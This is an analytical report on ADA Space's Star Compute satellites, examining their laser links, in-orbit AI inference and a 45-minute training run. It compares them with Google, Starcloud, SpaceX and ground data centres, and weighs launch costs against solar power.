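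Fast laser downlinks would weaken part of the case for computing in orbit. Zhao Hongjie, an executive vice-president of ADA Space, said that a single very detailed image can be hundreds of gigabytes and take tens of minutes to send, longer than one pass over a ground station (管, 2026, *竞逐太空计算赛道，中国抢先“落子”*). A 300-gigabyte image would take 40 minutes to send over a 1 Gbps radio link, but 24 seconds over a 100 Gbps laser link.

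In a similar example quoted by unwire.hk (2025), Zhejiang Lab's director, Wang Jian, said that a Chinese satellite observing the Sun produces 500 gigabytes of data a day but can send only 20 of them to the ground. At 100 Gbps, sending all 500 would take 40 seconds. The argument is stronger for satellites that collect much more data. Li Chao, the Three-Body network's chief engineer, told eHangzhou that one Earth-observation satellite can produce about 100 terabytes a day. Even at 100 Gbps, sending that much would take more than two hours of clear sky over a ground station.

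### What Group 02 carries

None of the launch reports gives the laser terminals' maker, speed, range or number per satellite. The number matters because a satellite in the middle of a chain needs two terminals, one facing forwards and one backwards, and probably a third for the ground.

ADA Space planned to test the laser network in orbit, among other technologies, according to 东方财富网's *朱雀二号一箭十星！国星宇航“星算”计划8颗卫星成功入轨* (2026). 智通财经 and 界面新闻 do not mention the network in their reports of the CAICT results from November, and no link test was publicly known by early December.

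This is weak evidence of a problem. Only seven weeks had passed since the launch, and satellites released by the same rocket start close together and need time to spread out. Zhejiang Lab took almost nine months to report links between six Group 01 satellites. Still, ADA Space chose which results to announce before and after its stock exchange listing, and a working laser network would have been worth announcing.

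Yusuan Xinghe, which probably owns two of the eight satellites, also plans to use lasers. Its planned network of 24 satellites would have fast links between satellites and run large AI models across several of them. *探索“天数天算”，琶洲太空智算星组两颗算力卫星成功发射* (代 and 冯, 2026) describes these capabilities as industry firsts but gives no link speed either. If the company's first two satellites are among the eight, it presumably depends on the terminals that ADA Space installed.

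### How many Group 01 satellites are linked?

Group 01's laser terminals have an advertised top speed of 100 Gbps, up from 10 Gbps for the equipment they replaced, according to 浙江日报 (2025). The plan was to join all 12 satellites into one network, which the newspaper compared to a distributed supercomputer. unwire.hk called it the first computing constellation with links all the way around an orbit.

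By February 2026 the lab had linked six satellites, half of the group. eHangzhou does not give the speed of these links, how long they lasted, or whether all six satellites were connected at once. The six could have formed a chain with five links or three separate pairs with one link each, whereas a full ring of 12 satellites has 12 links. The article also doesn't specify whether the links used lasers or microwaves, and the network has both. The satellites may therefore never have reached the advertised 100 Gbps in orbit.

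*China tests AI satellite swarm for space-based computing* (Seibo, 2026) adds that controllers had verified "distributed computing across the constellation". This seems a stronger claim than six linked satellites, but both articles rely on Zhejiang Lab, and Seibo gives no details of the computing task. The clearest practical example is the water survey of 6 February 2026, in which three satellites passed data to one another. eHangzhou's July article describes the network's links in general terms and gives no new count.

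浙江日报 reports that Group 01's 12 satellites provide 5 POPS and 30 terabytes of storage once lasers connect them. Without the missing links, 5 POPS is the total for 12 separate computers, and no single job can use all of it. The same applies to the 50 POPS of Star Compute as a whole. 杨 reported that the experts who raised heat removal at the April 2026 conference also listed networking as an unsolved problem.

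### Can the two groups form one network?

Eight satellites at Group 02's height are too few to form a ring of links around the Earth, though they could form a chain or several smaller clusters. If they were evenly spaced, the straight line between neighbours would almost touch the Earth's surface. A ring at that height needs at least nine satellites to keep every beam above most of the atmosphere. Twelve evenly spaced satellites at 500 kilometres can form a ring, because they are about 3,560 kilometres apart and the line between neighbours stays more than 260 kilometres above the ground.

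Connecting Group 02 to Group 01, as ADA Space intends, is harder still because the two groups probably fly in very different orbital planes. Group 01's rocket left Jiuquan at about 10:50 local solar time, and Group 02's at about 18:20. If both orbits are sun-synchronous and both rockets flew south, satellites from the two groups cross paths at a relative speed of about 12 kilometres per second. Two that reach a crossing point at nearly the same time would have a line of sight to each other for about 13 minutes. At 100 Gbps, they could exchange almost 10 terabytes in that time. Keeping the groups continuously connected would require frequent handovers to other satellites, and software that keeps working out new routes for the data.

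### The two Lanta satellites

Lanta Intelligence's two satellites, Guangchuan-03 and Guangchuan-04 (光传, roughly "optical transmission"), test this kind of networking. According to 东方财富网, they carry a large-aperture laser terminal for high speeds, a compact onboard processor, a new solar power system, and a module that combines laser communication with routing. Data that has to pass through several satellites needs routing, which means choosing which neighbouring satellite receives each piece next.

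Lanta's first two test satellites, launched in November 2024, tried out laser communication and flexible solar panels, Deng reported. Yicai Global adds that they completed several tests in orbit, but neither article gives a communication speed.

Nothing in the launch reports suggests that the Lanta satellites will connect with ADA Space's eight. LandSpace describes the Lanta satellites as a step towards large satellite internet networks, and the two customers appear to have shared only the rocket. The two groups of satellites entered almost the same orbit, so they could link if they were close enough and their terminals used compatible wavelengths, signals and search procedures. Neither customer has announced a common standard.

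### Why link speed matters

The amount of data that satellites have to exchange depends on how they share the work. Training a model across several satellites requires the most data exchange. Suppose two satellites train a model with 32 billion weights, each using a full copy of the model and different examples. At the end of each step, each satellite has its own *gradients*, numbers that measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The satellites have to average their gradients before they update the weights, or their copies will diverge.

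At 16 bits per weight, one set of gradients is about 65 gigabytes, which takes about five seconds to send at 100 Gbps. The satellites have to repeat the exchange at every step, so the exchanges in a 1,000-step run would take nearly an hour and a half. With more than two satellites, each exchange can take up to twice as long, depending on the method.

The table compares this with other kinds of data. The times assume that the link is already working at full speed.

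| What the satellite sends | Size | At 1 Gbps | At 10 Gbps | At 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer of about 350 words | 2 kilobytes | Under 0.1 milliseconds | Under 0.1 milliseconds | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Gradients for one training step | 65 gigabytes | 8.7 minutes | 52 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| A large raw image | 300 gigabytes | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 24 seconds |
| A full checkpoint of the model | 380 gigabytes | 51 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |

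A satellite that runs a trained model and sends down only its answer hardly needs a laser, since even a slow radio link of one megabit per second would deliver the 350-word answer in 16 milliseconds. The gradients from training are more than 30 million times the size of that answer.

The effect of a five-second wait depends on the length of each training step. A satellite that sustained 3.2 PFLOPS would process about 17,000 tokens per second with this model. If it exchanged gradients after every 100,000 tokens, it would compute for six seconds and then wait for five. With a million tokens between exchanges, it would compute for a minute and spend 8 per cent of the total time waiting. The connections between chips in a DGX H100 server could send the same 65 gigabytes in about 0.15 seconds.

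Engineers can reduce the traffic by storing gradients in fewer bits, or by having each satellite train alone for hundreds of steps before combining results. Both methods can make the model slightly worse. They would also make training less vulnerable to a broken link, which otherwise stops training on every satellite until the terminals reconnect.

Group 02 would gain little from training a model across several satellites, even with perfect links, because most of its computing power is in one satellite. Adding a second, 2-PFLOPS satellite would raise the rated speed by only about 6 per cent, and the smaller computer might not have enough memory for the model. For now, the links would be more useful for inference. A satellite that detects a fire while out of contact with the ground could send the location to another that is over a ground station.

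## What AI models have they run and trained in orbit?

ADA Space first ran a large language model in orbit in 2024, and in November 2026 it reported training one in orbit on the Libra 32P, the most powerful of the Group 02 satellites. CAICT confirmed that the satellite had trained and run Qwen3-32B and had completed 45 minutes and 33 seconds of continuous full-parameter training. That session may or may not have been the one that trained Qwen3-32B.

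### Qwen3 on Group 01

In November 2025, ADA Space uploaded a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to Group 01, which had been in orbit for six months. Engineers then sent the model questions from the ground. It generated each answer on board and the satellite sent it back, all within two minutes, according to China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026).

It is hard to judge how demanding this was, because neither China Daily nor *全球首次!通用大模型太空在轨部署成功* (管, 2026) gives the model's size. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, according to *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (Ding, 2025). Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters (weights), and the smallest can run on a phone. The Group 01 satellites already carried a model with 8 billion parameters at launch, according to unwire.hk, so a Qwen3 model of about that size is a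 reasonable guess.

A model of that size takes up about four gigabytes at four bits per weight. Uploading it at one megabit per second would take almost nine hours of contact, spread over many passes. In November 2026 ADA Space received a patent on dividing uploads into packages that fit successive passes over a ground station, according to ITBear's *星算卫星首次在轨验证生成式智能传输* (2026).

Almost all of the two minutes were spent on computing and handling the messages, in proportions that ADA Space has not published. Distance added very little, because a radio signal can travel to a satellite on the horizon and back in less than 20 milliseconds. The two minutes exclude any wait for a satellite to come into range.

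Wang Yabo, an executive vice-president of ADA Space, called this the first time anyone had sent a general-purpose large model from the ground to a working satellite constellation. Only the upload was new, because such models had run in orbit before. ADA Space tested one 13 times between 25 September and 5 October 2024, with several types of question and at different temperatures, according to Ukranews' *China's in-orbit satellite performs AI large-model tests*. Uploading lets an operator replace an outdated model without launching another satellite.

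After Qwen3, the company ran ByteDance's UI-TARS, a model that works with both images and text, and had it answer questions about pictures in January 2026. By February, Zhejiang Lab had ten models of its own on the same group of satellites.

### Controlling machines on the ground

On 3 April 2026, ADA Space announced that a model in orbit had controlled machines on the ground. Group 02 had not launched yet, so the model must have run on an earlier satellite, most likely one in Group 01. The system used a gateway from OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model operate other programs and devices. The gateway passes messages between the model and whatever it controls.

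CAICT's 19 checks covered the whole chain, according to 凤凰网:

1. A user enters an instruction.
2. The model on the satellite works out what the machine should do.
3. The satellite sends the result to the ground.
4. The machine carries out the action.
5. The machine reports its new state, so that the system can tell whether the action worked.

CAICT has not published the individual checks or the delay between instruction and action. 凤凰网 describes the machines only as "silicon-based agents" (硅基智能体), a term that 管 says includes self-driving vehicles, drones and robots.

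The delay determines what such a system can control. A walking robot corrects its balance hundreds of times a second, so it needs its own computer to stay upright. A model in orbit could choose the robot's next task, such as inspecting a particular valve, and leave the movements to the robot. If the delay was close to the two minutes of the Qwen3 test, the model could direct only slow work.

Coverage is also limited because all 12 Group 01 satellites share one orbital plane. A place in the middle latitudes passes under that plane twice a day and has a satellite in view for at most a few hours each time, so a robot that relied on Group 01 would be without it for most of the day.

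### Rebuilding video in orbit

The most recent test became public on 2 December 2026. ADA Space and TeleAI, the AI institute of China Telecom, used a Star Compute satellite to decode video, according to 科创板日报's *国星宇航联合中国电信完成首次智传网调用太空算力* (2026). A program on the ground turned 1080p video into a compact stream of tokens and sent it up over a link of less than 100 kilobits per second. A model on the satellite rebuilt the video in high definition from the tokens, and the satellite sent it back down. The safety review, upload, computing and return took one orbit or less, about 95 minutes. Neither partner has named the satellite or the group it belongs to.

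The companies say they compress the video about 40 times, which makes sense only relative to ordinary compressed video. A normal 1080p stream takes around four megabits per second, so compressing it 40 times more would bring it down to 100 kilobits. Uncompressed 1080p video takes about 1.2 gigabits per second and would still need 31 megabits after the same reduction, far too much for the link.

This could help a user with a weak transmitter, such as a rescue team in the mountains, reach viewers whose devices cannot decode the tokens themselves. But any viewer with a capable computer could decode them on the ground, in which case an ordinary relay satellite would be enough. A generative decoder also fills in missing detail with plausible guesses. These guesses matter little in a video call, but they could produce a wrong number plate or an injury that isn't there. ITBear reports that the announcement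 gave no price or date for a commercial service.

### How the training worked

Every test described so far was inference. To train a language model, as the Libra 32P did, a computer usually repeats four steps:

1. **Forward pass.** The computer runs a batch of text through the model. At each position, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next.
2. **Loss.** The computer checks the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is −ln *p*, averaged over the batch. It is 1.39 if the model gave the right token a probability of 25 per cent, and 0.69 at 50 per cent.
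3. **Backward pass.** The computer works back from the loss through each layer of the model, using the chain rule of calculus. This gives a gradient *g* for every weight.
4. **Weight update.** The computer moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest method, the new weight is *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small number called the learning rate.

All four steps ran in orbit, according to 智通财经, so the satellite did not need a computer on the ground to calculate the updates. The loss fell steadily over the run of 45 minutes and 33 seconds. ADA Space compares that length with runs of about 15 minutes by Google's prototype.

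Deng and Li take the falling loss as a sign that the model was learning effectively. It is good evidence that the computer worked, since a serious hardware error would probably have made the loss jump or turned it into a meaningless number. It is weaker evidence that the model became more useful, because the loss on training text also falls when a model memorises a few examples that it sees repeatedly. To rule this out, engineers measure the loss on text kept out of the training.

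How far the loss falls also depends on whether training starts from an untrained or a finished model. An untrained model with Qwen3's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens starts with a loss near 12, because it gives every token roughly the same probability. Its loss drops quickly as it learns which words are common. A finished model starts with a much lower loss and improves only slightly with more training. ADA Space has not published the loss values, the training text, the number of tokens, the number format or the share of the rated speed that the computer reached.

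### Did the 45-minute run use Qwen3-32B?

ADA Space has not said that the 45-minute run trained Qwen3-32B. Its notice, as reported by 智通财经, covers the training of Qwen3-32B and the satellite's rated speed under one heading, and the 45-minute run under another, where it doesn't name a model. ACN Newswire also separates the two, and Deng and Li write only that the satellite trained "an AI model".

界面新闻 comes closest to linking the two results. It says the industry recognises continuous full-parameter training of a medium-sized or larger foundation model as difficult, and it reports both results as progress on that problem. But it doesn't name the model in the 45-minute run either.

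The run may well have used Qwen3-32B, because CAICT confirmed that the same satellite had trained that model. But although ADA Space promoted these tests as world records, it did not claim 45 minutes of full-parameter training on a 32-billion-parameter model, which would have been much more impressive than either result alone. That omission is a good reason not to assume the run used Qwen3-32B.

"Training" can mean very different amounts of work, and the notice does not describe the training of Qwen3-32B as full-parameter. Engineers often adapt a large model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. For example, a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 26 million weights, while two 5,120 by 16 matrices have 164,000 in total, or 0.6 per cent as many. If ADA Space trained Qwen3-32B this way, the task was much easier than updating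 all 32 billion weights.

Full-parameter training can also be easy if the model is small. Many desktop computers have enough memory to train a model with a billion weights, which takes about 16 gigabytes plus working space. If the model was that small, the 45-minute run would show that the satellite can compute for that long without interruption, but it would be little evidence that the satellite can train large models.

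### How much memory does full-parameter training need?

The usual 16 bytes per weight are made up of several numbers. Most developers use a method called Adam, which keeps running averages of the gradients so that one unusual batch does not push a weight too far. The usual arrangement is:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes | Total for 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 | 64 GB |
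| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 | 64 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 | 128 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 128 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 128 GB |
| **Total** | **16** | **512 GB** |

The precise copy is needed because rounding would otherwise erase small updates. In a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.00001 would leave the weight unchanged, however many times the computer repeated it.

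The computer also needs memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass, which it reuses in the backward pass. Engineers can save much of this memory by discarding the results and recalculating them later. This adds roughly one extra forward pass, which raises the work from six operations per weight and token to about eight.

If the Libra 32P trained all of Qwen3-32B in the ordinary way, its processors must have at least half a terabyte of memory in total, which is more than the combined memory of six Nvidia H100s. The computer would therefore be a full server rather than one or two large chips. It would also need fast connections between the chips, because no single chip could hold the model and its running averages.

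Training can also be done with less memory. Storing the two running averages in 8 bits each instead of 32 cuts the total to about 320 gigabytes. Plain gradient descent keeps no averages and needs as little as 128 gigabytes if it also drops the high-precision copy of the weights, though it usually works badly for language models. LoRA needs little more than the 64 gigabytes of frozen weights, so it would fit on a single H100. The successful training of Qwen3-32B therefore does not show how much memory the satellite has. ADA Space could resolve this by publishing the training method.

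### How much can a model learn in 45 minutes?

At its rated speed of 32 PFLOPS, the Libra 32P would perform about 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in 2,733 seconds, enough to train Qwen3-32B on about 455 million tokens at 192 billion operations per token. The second column below assumes a more realistic 3.2 PFLOPS, a tenth of the rated speed.

| | At 32 PFLOPS | At 3.2 PFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in 45 minutes 33 seconds | 455 million | 46 million |
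| Share of Qwen3's original training data | 1 part in 79,000 | 1 part in 790,000 |
| Time to repeat the original training of Qwen3-32B | 7 years | 68 years |

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. Even at its full rated speed, the satellite would take longer to process them than the three to five years that ADA Space designs its satellites to last. It therefore cannot train a model like Qwen3-32B from scratch, and the company has not suggested that it did.

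Adapting a finished model is a much smaller job. To get a model to write reports in a certain format or answer questions about one field, a developer might use 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 25 million tokens in total. At 3.2 PFLOPS, the satellite could train on them once in about 25 minutes. As plain text they would be roughly 100 megabytes, which an operator could upload in 15 minutes at one megabit per second.

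If the training changed every weight, sending the new 64-gigabyte model down would take almost nine minutes at one gigabit per second. LoRA would produce a file of perhaps a few hundred megabytes, which would take seconds to send on the same link.

### Sorting images from the satellites' own cameras

Sorting images has the clearest benefit of the possible jobs, especially for urgent warnings. A picture of a wildfire often takes days to reach the commander by the usual route, according to 科技日报's *AI上天，卫星数据“地算”变“天算”* (2026). But some of that time is spent in a data processing centre, so faster software on the ground could also reduce the delay.

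Sorting also needs far less computing power than Group 02 has. A five-gigabyte picture might contain 600 million pixels, or about 1,500 tiles of 640 by 640 pixels. A good image-recognition network needs on the order of 100 billion operations per tile, or 150 trillion for the whole picture. The Zhijia X2, the one-kilogram computer that flew in 2024, could do this in about five seconds at its rated speed and probably within a minute in practice, so it's hard to justify a computer 1,000 times as fast for the same work.

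The dawn-dusk orbit is not ideal for photography either, because it is usually near sunrise or sunset on the ground below, with long shadows or very little light. Most Earth-imaging satellites pass over in mid-morning for this reason. The poor light may explain why ADA Space chose low-light cameras, which can also observe city lights and ships at night.

The large computers would be more useful if they also processed pictures from other satellites. Xie Lina, deputy director of CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute, told Deng and Li that computing satellites would receive data by laser from the satellites that collect it, and that disaster warnings could then take seconds instead of hours. CAICT tested Group 02, but her idea is reasonable. It depends on working laser links and on other operators fitting compatible terminals.

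If a model sorting images in orbit labels smoke as cloud and the satellite deletes the picture, nobody on the ground can correct the error. Faster computers don't remove this risk, but an operator can reduce it by storing the originals for a few days and sending down small previews.

### Answering questions from the ground

Group 02 has enough computing power to serve users on the ground at more than demonstration scale. If the Libra 32P sustained 3.2 PFLOPS, it could generate about 50,000 tokens a second with Qwen3-32B. That would be enough for 1,000 users at 50 tokens a second each, if its memory could hold all their conversations.

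Every user needs a satellite link to reach the model, and that link could instead pass the question to a data centre on the ground. Questions and answers are only a few kilobytes, so relaying them takes little capacity and adds only a fraction of a second. Computing in orbit has an advantage when no ground station is within reach of the satellite or its neighbours, for example over an ocean or after a disaster has destroyed the local network. It may also suit a customer who does not want the data to pass through another country.

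Data centres also have better models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them at a time, according to Fortune (2026). It has 75 times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, and at one byte each they would need nearly four times the memory of an eight-chip H100 server. A machine that needs only a smaller model could often carry one itself and keep working when no satellite is overhead.

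There is probably a market here, but a much smaller one than the hundreds of millions of machines in ADA Space's plan. CAICT confirmed that Qwen3-32B worked in orbit, but the published results don't include response time, number of users or cost per answer, so they don't help estimate the market's size.

### Training in orbit

Training in orbit makes the most sense when the data originates in space and is too large to send down. A satellite with a new type of camera could adapt its own model to that camera's pictures. Another Chinese satellite, Chenguang-1 (辰光一号), launched on 24 July 2026 to test a compact model that monitors the satellite's condition and is supposed to keep training on board, according to *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空* (李媛, 2026). The developer hopes the model will detect faults early and reduce ground controllers' work.

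Even for a model that monitors a spacecraft, the need for training in orbit is debatable. Temperatures, voltages and similar readings take up little space, so a satellite can usually send them to the ground. Engineers could train the model there, test it against known faults, and upload a small update. Testing is important because a badly trained model might ignore a real fault. Many kinds of training also need a person on the ground to label the examples, such as by marking which pictures show a fire.

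Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Deng and Li that much of the world's data processing will move to space because solar energy is abundant there. Chinese state television also cites the shortage of power and land for data centres. The energy argument applies to large training runs, which use a lot of electricity and do not need a quick response. But it depends on the cost of launching and replacing the hardware, and a 45-minute test does not show what that cost would be.

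In May 2026, ADA Space planned to train its models on the ground before sending them into space, and to develop fast links between satellites. The run on the Libra 32P is therefore most useful as an engineering test. According to ACN Newswire, CAICT found Star Compute's technical approach "initially feasible" and expected the results to inform further development.

Large-scale training will require the 400 training satellites in the plan. At a tenth of their planned total speed, they could repeat the original training of Qwen3-32B in about 19 hours if their laser links were fast enough for them to work as one machine.

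## How do they compare with other computers in orbit and on the ground?

东方财富网 calls Star Compute the largest computing constellation in orbit. This is probably true, although its computing capability equals that of about three servers on the ground. ADA Space says its training run lasted three times as long as the runs of Google's prototype satellite. This is accurate, but the runs involved different kinds of work.

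### Other computers in orbit

Google's satellite is part of Project Suncatcher, a research project on putting AI data centres in space. It launched on 1 October 2026, 13 days before Group 02, on a SpaceX flight shared with other customers. Google built it with the satellite company Planet, according to project lead Travis Beals in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). It carries four of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). By the end of the month it had returned its first response to a question. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) describes this as the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit.

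The American start-up Starcloud launched its first satellite, Starcloud-1, in November 2025, about a year before the Chinese satellites. It carried one Nvidia H100, a different chip from theirs, and ran a Google model, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). NPR calls the model a version of Gemini, but it was more likely Gemma, the family whose weights Google publishes. Starcloud also reported training NanoGPT, a very small language model, on the works of Shakespeare.

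Two Chinese test satellites, Jitianxing A-04 and Chenguang-1, launched on the same rocket on 24 July 2026. Jitianxing A-04 tests how well Chinese graphics processors work in space, and also carries a router and a laser terminal (Hu and Song, 2026, *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing*). Its processor comes from MetaX. Chenguang-1 tests servers and cooling equipment for a data centre that Beijing hopes to build in orbit, and 李媛 describes its results as important for choosing the technology. Neither satellite has a published computing speed.

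| Computer | Chip | Rated computing power | Satellites | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Compute, Group 01 | | About 5 POPS | 12 | Ran Qwen3 and models from Zhejiang Lab | ADA Space, Zhejiang Lab |
| Star Compute, Group 02 | | About 45 POPS | 8 | Trained and ran Qwen3-32B | 东方财富网 |
| Google's Suncatcher prototype | Four TPUs | | 1 | Answers simple questions with Gemma | NPR |
| Starcloud-1 | One Nvidia H100 | About 2 PFLOPS (FP8) | 1 | Ran a Google model and trained a very small one | NPR, Starcloud |
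| Jitianxing A-04 | MetaX graphics processor | | 1 | Testing the processor and a model that manages the satellite | 上观新闻 |
| Chenguang-1 | | | 1 | Testing servers, cooling and a model that detects faults | Hu and Song |

The figure for Starcloud-1 is Nvidia's rating for the chip without sparsity.

### Is Star Compute the largest?

No other network in the table comes close to 50 POPS. If Google's four TPUs are Trillium chips, the type it tested with a proton beam in 2025, they have a combined rating of about 7.3 POPS on 8-bit integers, less than a quarter of the Libra 32P's. The ranking would be the same even if the two Chinese test satellites had several processors each.

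A competitor would need only about 25 H100s in orbit to match all of Star Compute, though, and could fit that many in a few large satellites. As of late 2025, Starcloud planned to launch a second satellite, with several Nvidia chips, in October 2026. That satellite alone would narrow Star Compute's lead but probably not close it.

"Largest" also depends on what counts as a computing constellation. SpaceX has roughly 10,000 Starlink internet satellites in orbit, each with computers that direct data traffic. If those computers averaged 5 TOPS, less than a modern phone's AI chip, the fleet would match Star Compute's computing capacity. SpaceX doesn't publish the fleet's capacity or sell access to it, so leaving Starlink out is reasonable. The comparison also leaves out military satellites, because their operators rarely disclose what computers they carry.

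东方财富网 gives no ranking or list of competitors to support its claim. The claim is best read as "the highest published total". That total is a sum of hardware ratings, and one satellite accounts for two-thirds of it.

### The comparison with Google

NPR reported on launch day that Google's chips were to run Gemma for 15 minutes at a time because of limits on removing heat. Google had not yet switched the chips on, so this was a planned limit, while ADA Space's 45 minutes and 33 seconds is the length of one actual run.

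Google's satellite runs inference to answer simple questions, while ADA Space's was training a model. Google did not attempt a long training run on this satellite. Beals called the mission "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can work in space. Google wants the mission to last a year and plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them.

The 15-minute limit results largely from how much cooling equipment Google chose to launch. If the four chips and their electronics use 1.5 kilowatts, they would release 1.35 million joules in 15 minutes, enough to warm 100 kilograms of aluminium by 15 degrees. The satellite can absorb that heat and radiate it slowly afterwards, so it needs a much smaller radiator than it would for continuous work. Even so, the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the satellite, and Beals's team is looking for more efficient ways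 to cool the chips.

The comparison is some evidence that ADA Space built a larger cooling system, but not that Google tried to do the same and failed. At their rated speeds, the Libra 32P would do about 13 times as much computing in its 45 minutes as four Trillium chips would in their 15, mostly because it is a faster computer.

ADA Space compares its 45-minute run only with Google's, but Starcloud-1 would be a fairer comparison because it did train a model. That model, NanoGPT, is far smaller than Qwen3-32B, but the claimed record is for duration, and a small model can train for a long time. Whether 45 minutes is a record therefore depends on how long Starcloud's training ran.

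### SpaceX's satellites

SpaceX has the largest plans but had not launched any dedicated computing satellites by early December 2026. On 25 November, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved Starmind, SpaceX's proposed network of up to one million data-centre satellites. According to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026), SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half by November 2038 and all of them by November 2040. If it had only half in orbit at the 2038 deadline, it would have to launch almost 700 satellites a day to meet the 2040 deadline.

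The licence permits SpaceX to build the network but is little evidence that it can. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, reports that the FCC required no financial bond or environmental review, and declined to judge whether data centres in orbit make commercial sense. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, but SpaceX plans to put nearly all of them higher. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a competitor that asked the FCC to reject the application, but the conditions he describes are in the FCC's order.

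SpaceX's satellites would be far larger than ADA Space's, at 70 to 75 metres across (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). As of August, SpaceX planned to launch the first in late 2027 with a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI processors (Open Magazine, *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*). Nvidia rates the ground version at about 1,200 PFLOPS in FP8, so a satellite with the same speed would have about 24 times the computing power of Star Compute.

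That satellite doesn't exist yet, and its design may still change. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that on 1 December Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a new platform that SpaceX will build into Starmind satellites. SpaceX told investors in a filing that it would start deploying computing satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

ADA Space is therefore ahead of SpaceX in the AI computing it has put in orbit, but a single American satellite may overtake its whole network within a year or two.

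### How much is 50 POPS on the ground?

The Nvidia H100 is a convenient unit for this comparison because it has the same rating, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 8-bit integers and for FP8. The conversion therefore works whichever format ADA Space used:

50 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 25 H100s

That is equivalent to about three DGX H100 servers, which would fit in one or two cabinets. If ADA Space's figures assume sparsity, it is equivalent to only 13 H100s.

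Large data centres are thousands of times bigger. A site that supplies one gigawatt to H100s could run about 700,000 of them, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The table treats Colossus 2 as a one-gigawatt site filled with H100s, which probably understates both sites because newer chips do more computing per watt.

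| | Equivalent in H100s | Speed in FP8, in PFLOPS | Multiple of Star Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Compute, 20 satellites | 25 | 50 | 1 |
| Meta's cluster for training Llama 3 | 16,384 | 32,000 | 650 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| One-gigawatt site, such as Colossus 2 | 700,000 | 1,400,000 | 28,000 |

These are all rated speeds without sparsity. The gap in useful work is probably wider, because no one has yet shown that the satellites can work together on one job.

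ADA Space's targets for its full network of 2,800 satellites add up to 1.1 million P. If that is also an FP8 rating, the finished network would have slightly less computing capacity than the one-gigawatt site in the table. ADA Space expects to finish in the mid-2030s, and by then the largest sites on the ground will almost certainly be much bigger.

### Sunlight and launch costs

The main economic argument for computing in orbit is energy. A solar panel there can produce up to eight times as much electricity as one on the ground, according to Google's figures in Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and clouds never block it. It also needs no land or connection to the power grid. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, calls space the "only way to scale" data centres to meet future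 demand.

Launch costs are the main argument against computing in orbit. The satellite's operator gets free sunlight but has to launch the panels that collect it, a battery, and a radiator to remove the heat. For a 10-kilowatt computer, these weigh roughly 280 kilograms. The table shows the cost of launching them at four prices, converted at seven yuan to the dollar.

| Price per kilogram | Where the price comes from | Cost of launching 280 kg |
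|---|---|---|
| $21,000 | MERICS's estimate for launches in China | $6 million |
| $500 | Starcloud's chief executive | $140,000 |
| $200 | Google's projection for the mid-2030s | $56,000 |
| $30 | Starcloud's lowest figure | $8,400 |

Both of Starcloud's prices come from Canales's newsletter. Google's comes from a November 2025 paper in which the company argued that, at this price, the cost of launching a data centre could be roughly comparable to the cost of electricity for one on the ground.

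A 10-kilowatt computer on the ground uses 438,000 kilowatt-hours in five years. At a typical Chinese industrial price of 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 263,000 yuan, or about $38,000. Launching the power and cooling equipment costs about 160 times as much as the electricity it replaces, if MERICS's launch price is right. The two costs would be equal at a launch price of about $130 per kilogram, not counting the cost of building the equipment.

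The eightfold advantage in sunlight also saves little money, because solar panels on the ground are cheap. Producing an average of 10 kilowatts there takes about 300 square metres of panels, eight times as much as in orbit. At 0.7 yuan per watt, those panels cost about 42,000 yuan, which would pay to launch about 280 grams at MERICS's price. A ground site would also need land and a large battery for the night, but even with these it would cost far less than solar power in orbit.

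The shortage of grid connections is a better argument for very large projects, because a company that has to wait years for a gigawatt of power might pay extra to avoid the delay. This argument does not apply to a satellite like the Libra 32P, whose 10 kilowatts is about what three or four electric kettles use.

Launch capacity would have to grow greatly to meet SpaceX's goal of putting 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit every year. The company says this would take thousands of launches a year. According to Canales, US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of its Starship rocket.

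### Repairs and ageing hardware

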